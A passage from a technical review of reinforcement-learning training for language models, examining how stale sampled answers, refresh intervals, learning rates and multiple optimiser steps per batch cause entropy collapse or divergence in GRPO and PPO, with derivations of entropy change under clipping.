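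The sweep also has no run with fresh answers (S = 1). All three refresh intervals failed at the two highest learning rates, so those runs alone can't show that staleness was the cause. Its effect is visible at the two lower rates, where the runs with S = 8 survived and those with S = 32 failed. *GAC* (Xu, Su and colleagues, 2026) provides a partial control, in which the same 3B Llama model trained on fresh answers at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ without collapsing. That run used different problems and a lower sampling temperature, which makes the model favour its most likely tokens, so the comparison is only suggestive.

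### A lower learning rate may only postpone the failure

In every Llama run that collapsed, the learning rate η multiplied by the number of updates before collapse was 3.2 × 10⁻⁵, so halving the learning rate doubled that number of updates. Song and colleagues call this product a cumulative learning-rate budget. They also trained Qwen3-8B at S = 16 with three learning rates and found a budget of 6.4 × 10⁻⁵. Qwen3-8B was trained on a different set of problems, so the doubled budget could come from the data as easily as from the model.

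The budget makes a short trial misleading. At S = 32, cutting the learning rate from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁷ moves the collapse from update 32 to update 320. A developer who stopped after 300 updates would see a healthy run and might conclude that the lower rate had cured the problem. A further 20% cut, to 8 × 10⁻⁸, brings the run below the stability boundary, and the budget applies only to runs above it. The budget would put this run's collapse at update 400, but the run continued far beyond that.

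The timing may still depend on S, because the recorded times are less precise than their agreement suggests. A collapse appears in the logged reward only at a refresh, so every recorded time is a multiple of S. If the damage persists until the next refresh, a collapse recorded at update 160 could have happened between updates 145 and 160 when S = 16, and between 129 and 160 when S = 32. At η = 5 × 10⁻⁷, a collapse recorded at update 64 could have happened between updates 57 and 64 when S = 8, and between 33 and 64 when S = 32.

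These ranges rule out a collapse time inversely proportional to S. Under that rule, the S = 32 run at η = 5 × 10⁻⁷ would have collapsed at about update 15, but the copy taken at update 32 still worked. A milder effect is still possible. With S = 32, the policy could have failed about 20% sooner than with S = 16 at one learning rate, and almost twice as soon as with S = 8 at another, without changing the table. Song and colleagues calculate that a common Llama budget could be anywhere between 2.88 × 10⁻⁵ and 3.20 × 10⁻⁵.

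The researchers used one random seed for every setting except the 3B model at S = 32, which they trained with three seeds at each of eight learning rates. At the four higher rates, all three seeds collapsed at the same refreshed copy, and their average rewards before that differed by no more than 0.02. At the four lower rates, all three stayed stable for 500 updates. Chance therefore seems to matter little in this setup. But S = 32 has the coarsest timing, and repeating runs at one refresh interval cannot show whether the timing changes between intervals.

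### Using the two numbers to choose a learning rate

Song and colleagues recommend a coarse sweep to find the boundary and the budget for a given model and setup, then a trial of the chosen setting over the full intended length. A developer who wants to keep S × η at 2.56 × 10⁻⁶, the highest stable product in the Llama 3B results, would set the learning rate to 2.56 × 10⁻⁶ / S. If that setting turned out to be unstable, it should fail after about 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ / η updates, based on the budget.

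| Refresh interval | Learning rate | Expected failure if unstable | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.6 × 10⁻⁷ | update 200 | interpolation between tested rates |
| 32 | 8 × 10⁻⁸ | update 400 | tested, and stable |
| 64 | 4 × 10⁻⁸ | update 800 | **extrapolation beyond the tested intervals** |

The third column lists the minimum length of a useful trial. A 300-update test would give some information about the setting with S = 16 but almost none about the one with S = 64.

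Longer refresh intervals may also save less time than expected. Going from S = 32 to S = 64 halves the permitted learning rate. If we assume that progress per update is roughly proportional to the learning rate, the run needs twice as many updates to get as far. The longer interval then saves time only if it makes each update take less than half as long.

When the learning rate changes during training, the budget can be read as the sum of the rates used so far, but only while the run stays in the unstable regime. A schedule that starts above the boundary and decays below it could avoid the collapse, but the sweep did not include one.

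### How stale data could sustain a drift

Both regularities would follow if stale data repeatedly pushed the policy in the same direction. Song and colleagues model this in four steps.

**The bias grows with the gap.** The gap between the current and the sampling weights, which adds up the updates since the last refresh, makes the average gradient from stale answers differ from the one that fresh answers would give. Song and colleagues prove that the size of this difference, the staleness bias, is at most

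C × U × k × η

where k is the staleness of the batch in updates, U is the largest possible update before the learning rate scales it, and C measures how strongly the gradient responds to a change in the sampling policy. C has two parts, because the older policy writes different answers and also changes the importance ratios. The bound follows the same sawtooth as the staleness, so its average is proportional to (S − 1) × η / 2.

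The bias may reinforce the drift, because the bound limits the size of the bias but not its direction. A bias back towards the sampling weights would slow the drift, as clipping does.

Dividing by the group's standard deviation can make a stale update too large or too small. Suppose the sampling policy solves a problem 10% of the time and the current policy 20%. For rewards of 0 and 1, the standard deviation is √(q(1 − q)), where q is the success rate, so it is 0.30 for the older policy and 0.40 for the newer one. GRPO divides by 0.30 because the answers came from the older policy, which makes the update a third larger than it would be with fresh answers. On an easy problem where the success rate has risen from 80% to 90%, the stale update is a quarter too small.

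This calculation assumes large groups, a correction by the whole-answer ratio and no clipping. The effect vanishes with groups of two or three answers. The calculation shows that hard problems can add to the drift, but not that they do so on balance in a real run.

**Above a threshold, the drift sustains itself.** Let s be the *coherence* of the updates in one refresh cycle, from 0 when they have no common direction to 1 when they all move the weights the same way at full speed. The model says that the next cycle's coherence is

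s(next) = Φ(γ × s)

where the gain γ is proportional to (S − 1) × η, and Φ is a curve that rises from 0 and levels off at 1. One simple choice is Φ(r) = r / √(1 + r²). With a gain of 0.8, a coherence of 0.5 falls to 0.37, then 0.28, and dies away. With a gain of 2, a coherence of only 0.1 grows to 0.20, 0.37 and 0.59 and settles at 0.87. The threshold for this curve is a gain of 1. Since the gain depends on (S − 1) × η, the model has a stability boundary at a nearly constant S × η.

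The runs used AdamW, a variant of the Adam optimiser, which divides each weight's average recent gradient by that gradient's typical recent size. If all of a weight's gradients double, its step hardly changes. A stronger bias can therefore make the updates point in more similar directions, but it can speed up the drift only up to a limit. Once the speed has levelled off, the distance covered is proportional to the number of updates times the learning rate η. If collapse happens at a fixed distance from the starting weights, it then happens at a fixed cumulative learning rate, whatever the refresh interval S. Below the threshold, the updates mostly cancel, so the distance grows only with the square root of the number of updates, and a stable run can last much longer than the budget would imply.

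Only some of these steps have a proof behind them.

| Step | Standing |
|---|---|
| The gap is the sum of the intervening updates | True by definition |
| The bias is at most proportional to the staleness times η | Proved, if gradients and updates are bounded and the policy changes smoothly with its weights |
| The bias reinforces the drift | Assumed |
| The direction of the drift survives a refresh | Assumed |
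| Sustained drift becomes possible above a threshold | Proved for the equation for s, not for GRPO itself |
| The drift reaches the same constant speed for every S | Assumed, with a simplified picture of Adam as the reason |
| Collapse happens at a fixed distance from the start | Assumed |
| Collapse then comes at a nearly fixed cumulative learning rate | Proved from the two assumptions above |

The simplest version of the model doesn't fit the measurements. At S = 32, the run with a learning rate of 8 × 10⁻⁸ was stable and the run at 10⁻⁷ collapsed, so the gain at 10⁻⁷ was at most 1.25 times the threshold. According to the curve above, the drift would then be at most 60% of its full speed, and doubling the learning rate would raise it to about 92%. The run at 10⁻⁷ should therefore have needed at least 1.5 times the cumulative learning rate of the run at 2 × 10⁻⁷ to collapse, but the ratio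 calculated from the recorded times is at most 1.25.

A shared budget can be this close to the boundary only if the drift jumps to nearly full speed as soon as it can sustain itself. Song and colleagues show that a more sharply bending Φ would produce such a jump, but they constructed that curve as an illustration rather than deriving it from their runs.

One could test the mechanism by computing gradients from stale and fresh answers at the same weights and checking whether the difference points along the drift. One could also record the applied updates to see whether their direction persists after a refresh, and measure how far the weights have moved when the reward collapses. Song and colleagues list these checks as requirements of the model but do not report doing them.

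### The gradient cosine as a warning sign

If training drifts in a consistent direction before it collapses, consecutive gradients might point in similar directions. Their *cosine similarity* is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposed. Xu and colleagues proposed it as an early warning of collapse after training Qwen3-1.7B on MATH with lags of 0, 8, 16 and 32 updates. With no lag, 91% of the cosines after update 50 were within 0.05 of zero, and none exceeded 0.1 in size. With a lag of 8, the cosine spiked around update 180, and the reward collapsed around 220. With a lag of 16, the cosine began to rise around update 80, about 70 updates before the collapse.

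They then used this signal to limit updates. When the cosine's absolute value exceeds 0.05, their method shrinks the part of the gradient that lies along the previous gradient, and from 0.3 upwards it skips the update. With a lag of 16, this raised the model's average accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks from 32.9% to 38.4%, close to the 38.9% it reached with fresh answers. The improvement suggests that the alignment contributes to the damage, but shrinking and skipping updates also makes the policy move more slowly, which might have helped on its own.

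Song and colleagues found a much later warning. In all three seeds of their 3B runs at S = 32 and η = 10⁻⁷, the cosine fell to about 0.05 after the early rise in reward and climbed again only shortly before the collapse. An earlier version of their paper described the cosine as persistently high before every collapse, often near 1, so even the basic observation needs an independent check.

Their explanation for a late warning is that the cosine and the optimiser give the weights different importance. The cosine uses raw gradients, so the weights with the largest and noisiest gradients dominate it. Adam rescales each weight separately, so weights with tiny gradients can move just as fast. When consecutive average gradients are nearly equal, the cosine is approximately

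R / (1 + R)

where R is the squared length of the average gradient divided by the total variance of the noise. Suppose one group of weights contributes a millionth of that variance, but within the group the signal is ten times the noise. If the other weights have no signal, R is 10⁻⁶ × 10², or 0.0001, and so is the cosine. In the simplified picture of Adam, the weights in this group would nevertheless drift at 99.5% of full speed.

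These numbers are illustrative, not measured, and they show why a low cosine does not guarantee that a run is safe. The model also depends on the assumption that the raw signal grows just before failure, because the theory does not imply that the cosine will rise at all.

Another candidate is the size of the gradient. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to solve problems over several turns with tools. In one of their runs, the gradient size spiked briefly and the run then collapsed rapidly, which left little time to react.

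### Do the findings hold elsewhere?

*Cool the Sampler, Not the Learner* (Pan, 2026) is the closest thing to an independent replication. Pan trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. Unlike the Llama runs, Pan's runs multiplied each token's gradient by its importance ratio, capped at 2. With a refresh interval of 192, all three seeds at η = 2 × 10⁻⁶ collapsed around updates 185 to 190, before the first refresh. Two seeds at 1.5 × 10⁻⁶ and two at 10⁻⁶ stayed stable for the full 300 updates.

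A boundary between learning rates therefore exists here too, but it lies between products of 2.88 × 10⁻⁴ and 3.84 × 10⁻⁴, more than 100 times as high as for Llama. The model, the problems, the answer length and the correction all differ, and the experiments don't show which of them accounts for the gap.

Pan's runs also support the distinction between preventing a collapse and postponing it. At a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁶, refreshing every 96 updates kept all three seeds stable for 300 updates. Their cumulative learning rate had then reached 6 × 10⁻⁴, well past the roughly 3.7 × 10⁻⁴ at which the runs with the longer interval failed. Lowering the learning rate instead of refreshing more often led to lower accuracy. The runs that refreshed every 96 updates ended at about 86% on held-out problems, while those with S = 192 ended at 82% with a learning rate of 1.5 × 10⁻⁶ and 79% with 10⁻⁶.

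Stability depended on more than the product S × η. When Pan lowered the sampling temperature from 1 to 0.8 without changing S or η, the runs with S = 192 no longer collapsed. At the original temperature, a 7-billion-parameter model failed at about update 120, sooner than the smaller model.

Pan also measured the KL divergence between the two policies, which grew roughly exponentially between refreshes. This looks more like feedback that is still building up than drift at a constant speed, which would make the divergence grow with the square of the number of updates while the policies are close. In the three failing runs, the divergence passed 1 between 5 and 20 updates before the severe loss of accuracy, but its early growth did not predict which runs would fail.

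The experiments of Xu and colleagues are harder to reconcile with a fixed budget. Their Qwen3-1.7B runs all used η = 10⁻⁶, and with lags of 8, 16 and 32 they collapsed at about updates 220, 150 and 130. The cumulative learning rate at collapse therefore fell from about 2.2 × 10⁻⁴ to 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ as the lag grew. This is consistent with the drift model if the speed had not yet levelled off at the shorter lags, but then the budget depends on S.

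Even plain GRPO can train at longer lags without collapsing than the Llama numbers suggest. In *Gibbs-Gap Policy Optimization for Off-Policy RL with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), Qwen3-1.7B-Base still solved 39% of benchmark problems after 8,000 updates with a refresh interval of 128. The Llama boundary would limit the learning rate at that interval to about 2 × 10⁻⁸. Long lags may still reduce accuracy, though. *Asynchronous LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports 35% accuracy for plain GRPO on Qwen3-1.7B at a fixed delay of 128 updates, compared with 59% for a method designed for stale data.

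Both Song's schedule and a fixed delay give every answer in a batch the same age. *Asynchronous LLM Post-Training* points out that in a working asynchronous system, longer answers take longer to generate and so tend to arrive older. The surrogate objective is also least reliable for long answers, so the average staleness could understate the danger. Huang and colleagues saw a run collapse with a lag of only two updates. It trained on long, multi-turn tasks and corrected for the lag with a capped whole-answer ratio.

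## Taking several optimiser steps on each batch

Synchronous training also produces stale data if the trainer takes several optimiser steps on each batch before sampling again. He et al. (2025) compared one, two and four steps per batch. Taking more than one made entropy fall quickly and lowered the final test score. In later studies, extra steps consistently sped up changes in entropy, but the results for accuracy conflicted.

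### Stale answers or small mini-batches?

He et al. started from a 7-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had trained to write long solutions. Each batch had 64 problems with 16 answers each, and each answer could be up to about 16,000 tokens long. The learning rate was 10⁻⁶, with no entropy bonus. With one update per batch, the model scored 69.2% on AIME 2024, 53.3% on AIME 2025 and 50.5% on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, after 2,700 updates.

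The researchers increased the number of optimiser steps per batch by splitting the batch and by making repeated passes over it. They then added three runs to find the cause of the damage.

| Inner updates | Problems sampled | Problems per update | Passes | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 | 64 | 1 | gradual decline |
| 2 | 64 | 32 | 1 | **early collapse** |
| 2 | 64 | 64 | 2 | **early collapse** |
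| 4 | 64 | 16 | 1 | **early collapse** |
| 4 | 64 | 64 | 4 | **early collapse** |
| 1 | 32 | 32 | 1 | no early collapse |
| 1 | 16 | 16 | 1 | no early collapse |
| 4 | 256 | 64 | 1 | **early collapse** |

In the runs with two or four updates on 64 problems, entropy fell to very small values within a few training steps (one step means sampling a batch and learning from it). After that, the test score no longer improved consistently. The run with one update improved more slowly but steadily and ended with the best score.

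Splitting a batch makes the answers stale and the gradients noisier. The runs with 32 and 16 problems separate the two effects, because they updated on equally small mini-batches but always used fresh answers. Neither collapsed early, and each eventually overtook the run with the same mini-batch size and stale answers. Noisy gradients alone therefore don't explain the collapse.

In the last run in the table, He and colleagues sampled 256 problems at a time, hoping to give the policy more varied answers and stop it from settling on one solution. Entropy still collapsed, perhaps even faster. This run also gives the cleanest comparison in the table, because each update used 64 problems, as in the baseline, and each answer was used only once. The main difference was that the answers could be up to three updates old, which also allowed the clip to act on them.

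Repeated passes carry an additional risk because later passes over a finite batch fit its noise (*When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament*, 2026). For example, if a wrong method happened to produce a correct answer, four passes reinforce that method four times. The runs that only split their batches also collapsed, so the collapse doesn't require reuse.

All these runs used the same learning rate. A lower rate might have made four updates safe, as the trade-off between refresh interval and learning rate in the previous section suggests.

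### With one update, the clip has nothing to do

At the first gradient step on a fresh batch, every importance ratio is 1, so the clip has no effect. If the trainer makes only one update per batch, as in the *DeepSeekMath* run, it discards the batch before computing another ratio.

The clip therefore does not limit the size of a single update. With one update per batch, even if a high learning rate made that step double a token's probability, the resulting ratio of 2 would never be calculated. Only the learning rate, the optimiser's own scaling and limits, and the averaging over many answers keep the step small. With four updates per batch, the clip has no effect on the first but can remove gradients from the other three.

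A lagging sampler or differences in software can move even the first ratios away from 1.

*When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* proves that, for any number of passes, if the steps are small enough, the expected clipped update leaves a policy unchanged exactly when the unclipped update does. Extra passes therefore don't change which policies training can stop at in this idealised setting. The proof averages over all possible answers, so it doesn't cover the effect of the clip while it is active or the effect of reusing a finite batch.

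### A record of 74 runs

*Unlocking the Critic* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports many more runs, but they are less controlled. The paper mainly studies PPO's value model, or critic, which the researchers wanted to reuse as a source of rewards. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, at first with 2 to 16 updates on each batch of 256 to 1,024 answers. Many of these runs failed, and the researchers switched to a *single-update rule*, taking one optimiser step on the full batch before generating new answers.

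They later went through their logs and kept the 74 runs that had reached at least 60 training steps. They took each run's average entropy over the first ten steps as its starting value. They counted a run as collapsed if its entropy fell below 0.35 times that value, and as diverged if it rose above 1.8 times that value. For a starting entropy of 0.32, the limits are about 0.11 and 0.58. Three later runs that started at about 0.32 had drifted down to 0.21 or 0.22 after 300 steps, well inside the limits.

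| Updates per batch | Answers per batch | Failed | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several | all sizes | 23 | 29 | 79% |
| One | 1,024 | 0 | 25 | **0%** |
| One | other sizes | 8 | 20 | 40% |

Among the runs that failed with several updates, entropy fell towards zero in some and kept rising in others. Gradients were also larger, with a median size at the end of training between 0.27 and 0.89 in the groups with several updates, compared with 0.10 in the runs with one update on 1,024 answers.

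These counts do not come from a controlled comparison, because the runs also differed in starting model, maximum answer length, upper clipping limit and reward. Most of the early runs with several updates used an upper limit of 0.28 instead of 0.2, and this limit affects whether entropy rises or falls. Li and colleagues found that the failures with several updates came from three different starting checkpoints, and that all eight runs with several updates and the ordinary limit of 0.2 also failed. Neither the starting model nor the higher limit can therefore account for all the failures.

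The reward is harder to rule out as a cause. The runs with one update on 1,024 answers include those with the final, calibrated reward, which the researchers developed partly to stop the policy from exploiting the critic. None of the eight single-update failures used that reward. Three withheld the correct labels without a calibrated replacement, four used the critic's raw score as the reward, and one used a fixed threshold on that score. All eight also had only 256 or 512 answers per batch, so we can't tell from the record whether the batch size or the reward caused the failures.

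The count omits all three runs with 16 updates, which stopped before step 60. If they stopped because they were failing, the count understates the danger of many updates. "Stable" also refers only to entropy, so several runs that used the critic's continuous score as a reward count as stable even though their accuracy peaked and then declined.

The record strongly suggests that taking several updates on each batch was unreliable in this project, but it doesn't show how often other developers should expect it to fail. Estimating that rate would require runs with the same starting model, reward and batch size that differ only in the number of updates per batch.

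### From PPO to GRPO

These runs used PPO with a critic. GRPO has no critic but shares PPO's importance ratio and clip, so the effects of stale answers should carry over.

An inaccurate critic also distorts PPO's update, because PPO subtracts the critic's prediction from the reward to get a separate advantage for each token. In many of the 74 runs, the critic supplied the reward as well. All eight single-update failures involved such a reward or missing labels, and they have no direct counterpart in GRPO with a program that checks each answer. The seven runs that used one update and the correct labels throughout are the closest to GRPO in this respect, and all seven were stable.

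The minimum batch size of 1,024 does not carry over to GRPO. The smallest fresh batch that He and colleagues used had 256 answers, 16 for each of 16 problems, and entropy did not collapse early in that run.

*Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (Jin, Gao and colleagues, 2025) tested GRPO itself by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with one, two or four updates per batch, with the other settings fixed. The table gives averages over five mathematics benchmarks. The last column is the share of problems that the model solved at least once in 64 attempts.

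| Updates per batch | Entropy | Average accuracy | Solved at least once in 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.118 | 44.1% | 74.4% |
| 2 | 0.023 | 44.8% | 73.2% |
| 4 | 0.018 | 45.0% | 71.3% |

Extra updates raised the training reward but hardly changed average accuracy on new problems. The model also solved fewer problems when given 64 attempts at each. This fits the loss of entropy, because when answers hardly vary, later attempts are unlikely to succeed where earlier ones failed. With a higher upper clipping limit, entropy rose, and extra updates made it rise faster. Jin and colleagues conclude that more updates amplify whatever change in entropy clipping already tends to cause. This could help explain why the PPO runs failed both when entropy fell and when it rose.

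Taking a single update per batch does not always prevent entropy collapse in GRPO. In *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compared one update per batch with eight, using the same 7B model and training problems as Jin and colleagues. In both runs, entropy started at about 0.25, dropped sharply within 50 training steps and soon approached zero. Average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks was still higher with one update, at 50.1% against 45.5%. On a 4B Qwen3 model, the figures were 50.1% and 44.8%.

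Staleness is only one possible reason for this gap. Each batch had 256 answers, so each of the eight updates averaged over only 32 of them, while the single update averaged over all 256. The researchers raised the single update's learning rate from 10⁻⁶ to 2.83 × 10⁻⁶ to compensate for the larger mini-batch, but the eight updates still had a combined learning rate of 8 × 10⁻⁶ per batch, almost three times as much. The paper also reports the 7B model's results inconsistently, since a second table gives the eight-update scores under the single-update label. The text agrees with the higher figure for one update, so the label in the second table is probably wrong.

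The higher learning rate may also explain why entropy fell here even with a single update. Jin and colleagues' run with one update ended with an entropy of 0.118 on the same model and problems, so the difference must come from something else in the training setup. He and colleagues also saw no early collapse with one update, but they started from a model that had already learned to write long solutions.

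### A lagging sampler that did no harm

Mroueh, Dupuis and colleagues (2026) report a more favourable result for old data in *Revisiting Group Relative Policy Optimization*: off-policy GRPO either matched or clearly outperformed the on-policy version. Their preferred version keeps the sampler's weights fixed for ten updates but samples new answers for each update, so the refresh interval is 10 and staleness ranges from zero to nine. They distinguish this from taking ten updates on the same answers, which they also tested.

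| Model | Penalty weight | Token limit | Sampler refreshed every update | Sampler refreshed every 10 updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 0.1 | 200 | 45%, or 50% after filtering | 50% |
| 1.5B | 0.001 | 4,096 | 30.2% | 30.5% |
| 7B | 0 | 4,096 | about 50% | about 50% |

The penalty is for moving away from the reference model. The first row gives the best accuracy on GSM8K, the second the mean accuracy on AIME 2024 over training, and the third the training reward.

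The claim that old data is better comes from the smallest model, where on-policy training was unstable and peaked at 45%. But on-policy training also reached 50% when the researchers removed groups in which all answers had the same score, so the lagging sampler had no advantage over this filtered run. Such groups affect the gradient only through the penalty, so the plain on-policy run may have suffered from too strong a penalty rather than from fresh data.

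The other two experiments support the weaker claim that a lag of up to nine updates did no visible harm. The 1.5B model's mean score on MATH-500, another mathematics benchmark, was 85.2% with fresh answers and 84.7% with the lagging sampler. For the 7B model, refreshing the sampler less often made training about 1.35 times as fast, although the speed varied widely within both runs.

Reuse alone doesn't explain the difference from He and colleagues' results. Their run with 256 problems didn't reuse answers either, and its entropy still collapsed, though it had the same kind of schedule as the lagging sampler, with an interval of only 4. In Mroueh and colleagues' test of reuse on the smallest model, ten updates on the same answers made each pass over the training problems ten times slower, and accuracy improved more slowly over the one pass they ran.

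Several other settings could explain why the lag looked harmless:

- **What the researchers measured.** Mroueh and colleagues report accuracy, reward and the distance from the reference model, but not entropy. A run can gain reward while its entropy collapses, as both runs of Xu and colleagues did.
- **Restraint on the policy.** The smallest model had a strong penalty and answers of at most 200 tokens, which keeps the policies close and the surrogate more reliable. It also sampled at a temperature of 0.1, so its answers varied little from the start. He and colleagues used a temperature of 1, no penalty and answers up to 80 times as long.
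- **Length of training.** The 1.5B run made one pass over its training problems in about 24 hours. For the 7B model the paper gives a limit of 400 steps, although the axis of its reward plot extends to 7,000. He and colleagues found that the advantage of fresh answers appeared only after enough training.

No experiment changes these settings one at a time. The penalty can't be the whole explanation, because the 7B run didn't use one. All three comparisons lack entropy measurements, so they are better evidence that reward can hold up under a moderate lag than that the policy remains stable.

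Mroueh and colleagues also derive a lower bound on how much an update improves the reward, which they use to justify moderate lags. For a single problem and rewards between 0 and 1, it is

J(new policy) − J(current policy) ≥ L − 2 × (1 − σ)/σ × TV(new, sampling) − 2 × TV(current, sampling)

Here L is the average advantage weighted by the whole-answer ratio, σ is the standard deviation of the sampling policy's rewards, and TV is the total variation distance between distributions over whole answers. The last term is zero for a fresh sampler and grows with the lag. The second term becomes very large when the sampling policy almost always succeeds or almost always fails, because σ is then close to zero.

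As written, the bound can never guarantee an improvement. With rewards between 0 and 1, two policies' average rewards differ by at most their total variation distance, so L is at most TV(new, sampling)/σ. Since σ is at most 0.5 for these rewards, the first penalty is always at least as large as L. The proof allows for rewards between −1 and 1, and using the actual range halves both penalties. The corrected bound can guarantee an improvement, but only if the current policy is still close enough to the sampling policy. It doesn't show that a lag of ten updates meets that condition.

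### Early speed against final score

Extra updates are attractive because they cost so little time. He and colleagues measured 1,000 training steps on 32 processors.

| Updates per batch | Generation | Updates | Other work | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 hours | 8 hours | 18 hours | 116 hours |
| 2 | 87 hours | 10 hours | 17 hours | 114 hours |
| 4 | 90 hours | 12 hours | 16 hours | 118 hours |

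With four updates per batch, the model makes 4,000 updates in almost the same time as 1,000 with one, so the first 1,000 take about 30 hours instead of 116. However, each update uses only a quarter as many answers, and in these experiments the faster start led to a lower final score. Extra updates may still be worthwhile for a short run that stops before a run with one update per batch would overtake it.

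The trade-off varies by task. *LORE* (2025), which describes a language model for judging search results, found that on-policy training kept entropy almost constant but limited performance gains. Off-policy training with a higher upper clipping limit performed best because it let entropy fall slowly.

Performance also does not always change steadily with the number of updates. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) varied the number of passes over each batch in a task where informative batches were rare. GRPO's final error was 4.3% with one pass, 37.6% with two, 6.3% with four, 3.3% with eight and 1.1% with sixteen. Comparing only one and two passes would have made reuse look much worse than a single pass, even though sixteen passes gave the lowest error.

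Two updates can also work for a large reasoning model if something else keeps its entropy from collapsing. He et al. trained their released model Skywork-OR1-Math-7B with two updates per batch and an entropy bonus that adjusted automatically during training. The model reached 69.8% on AIME 2024 and 52.3% on AIME 2025, close to their single-update baseline. They advise against this bonus when the number of updates is large, because entropy remained unstable with four.

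He and colleagues recommend that developers with more processors use larger fresh batches instead of extra updates. Going from 32 to 256 processors only cut the time to generate 1,024 answers from 375 to 205 seconds, because the batch was not finished until the longest answer was. When they used the extra processors to sample more problems, or more answers per problem, and still took one update per batch, the test score improved in a similar total training time.

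## Why entropy falls in some runs and rises in others

Extra optimiser steps on each batch made entropy collapse in some runs and grow out of control in others. Entropy falls when updates make already likely tokens more likely, and rises when they make rare tokens more likely. Ratio clipping changes the balance between these two effects because it mostly removes the gradients of rare tokens. Clipping starts only once the policy has moved away from the one that generated the answers, so it has more effect when updates are stale.

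### Which tokens raise or lower entropy

A language model computes a score, called a *logit*, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities:

pₐ = exp(zₐ) / (sum of exp(z) over the vocabulary)

where zₐ is the logit of token a. An update changes the logits, and the resulting change in entropy depends on the derivative of H = −Σ p ln p, which *Information-Time Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) gives as

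∂H/∂zₐ = −pₐ (ln pₐ + H)

Raising a token's logit therefore lowers entropy if the token's probability is above e^(−H) and raises entropy if it is below. Multiplying each derivative by the change in that logit, Δzₐ, and adding up gives the first-order change in entropy:

ΔH ≈ −Σ pₐ (ln pₐ + H) Δzₐ = −Cov(ln p, Δz)

The second step works because −H is the average of ln p. The covariance is positive if tokens with above-average log-probability also get above-average increases in their logits. If the update moves each logit by the learning rate η times the token's advantage A, then

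ΔH ≈ −η × Cov(ln p, A)

Suppose three tokens have probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. Their log-probabilities are −0.357, −1.609 and −2.303, and the entropy is 0.802. If only the likeliest token earns a reward of 1 and the others earn 0, the covariance is

0.7 × (−0.357) − (−0.802) × 0.7 = +0.31

If only the rarest token earns the reward, it is

0.1 × (−2.303) − (−0.802) × 0.1 = −0.15

Entropy falls in the first case and rises in the second. With η = 0.1, the formula predicts a fall of 0.0312 in the first case, and the exact fall is 0.0315. Rewarding the middle token gives −0.16, so it also raises entropy. In this example, rewarding a token lowers entropy only if its probability is above e^(−0.802), or about 0.45. Penalties have the opposite effect, so penalising the rarest token lowers entropy.

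Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, present this account with two theorems. The formula above is their second, which they credit to Jiacai Liu. It applies to the natural policy gradient, a method that developers rarely use for language models because it needs expensive second-order calculations. Their first theorem, for the ordinary policy gradient, has an extra factor of p:

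ΔH ≈ −η × Cov(ln p, p × A)

The extra factor appears because the policy samples likely tokens more often. With the average advantage subtracted, the covariances in the example become +0.10 for the most likely token, −0.07 for the middle one and −0.03 for the rarest. The signs stay the same, but rewarding a rare token now raises entropy much less.

Both theorems treat every logit as a separate parameter, but a model's logits all depend on the same weights. To derive the covariance formula, *CE-GPPO* (2025) further assumes that advantages average to zero at each position, whereas GRPO's advantages average to zero over a group of answers. After an early mistake, for example, nearly every possible next token may lead to a wrong answer and so have a negative advantage.

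### How well the formula fits real training

Cui and colleagues tested their first theorem on Qwen2.5-7B with fresh answers, treating each whole answer as a single choice. The covariance and the rate at which entropy fell followed similar curves, high at first and low later. The covariance stayed positive throughout, which fits the steady fall in entropy. It was larger for easy problems, where the answers the model already favours tend to be correct.

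Two curves that both start high and level off will look alike even if neither causes the other. Jin and colleagues made a stricter comparison on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. In five training setups, they correlated both versions of the covariance with the change in entropy between consecutive training steps. The correlations were generally weak. The researchers suspect the optimiser is the reason, because the theorems assume plain gradient steps while the runs used AdamW, which rescales the step for each weight.

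The more general formula, which uses the changes in the logits, needs no assumption about the optimiser. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (Yu, Li and Wu, 2026) applied it to successive checkpoints of Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B, calculating the covariance over the full vocabulary. The formula correctly predicted whether entropy would rise or fall in 95.5% of cases, excluding one failed run. This confirms the approximation but doesn't help to forecast a run, because anyone who has the logits of both checkpoints can compute their entropies directly. The step from advantages to logits is less reliable than this approximation.

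The formula also leaves out clipping. If rewards are independent of the answers, the covariance between log-probability and advantage is zero on average, so by the formula entropy should stay constant. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) reports that it doesn't in practice, because clipping clearly affects entropy.

### How clipping changes the direction

The upper clipping limit affects only tokens with positive advantages, and the lower limit affects only tokens with negative advantages. Rare tokens reach both limits more easily. If a token has probability 0.9, its probability can rise by a factor of at most 1.11, so an upper limit of 1.2 never affects it. A token with probability 0.01 reaches that limit when its probability rises to 0.012. To reach a lower limit of 0.8, the rare token's logit has to fall by only 0.23 relative to the other logits, while the logit of a token with probability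 0.99 has to fall by 3.26.

The upper clipping limit mostly stops rare tokens in good answers from becoming more likely, which lowers entropy compared with an unclipped update. The lower limit mostly stops rare tokens in bad answers from becoming even rarer, which raises entropy. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) derives these effects by splitting the first-order change in entropy into one term for the unclipped update and one for each limit.

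Whether entropy rises or falls depends on the token distribution. The proof requires one token to hold nearly all the probability at a position, about 0.987 for a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens and a small learning rate. Most positions met this condition in a run that trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on school-level word problems, where the top token had a probability of at least 0.99 at 63% of positions before training and at 86% after 360 steps. When Park and colleagues trained a randomly initialised model with nearly uniform probabilities, clipping had no consistent effect on entropy. The theorem also covers only a single update on one sampled token.

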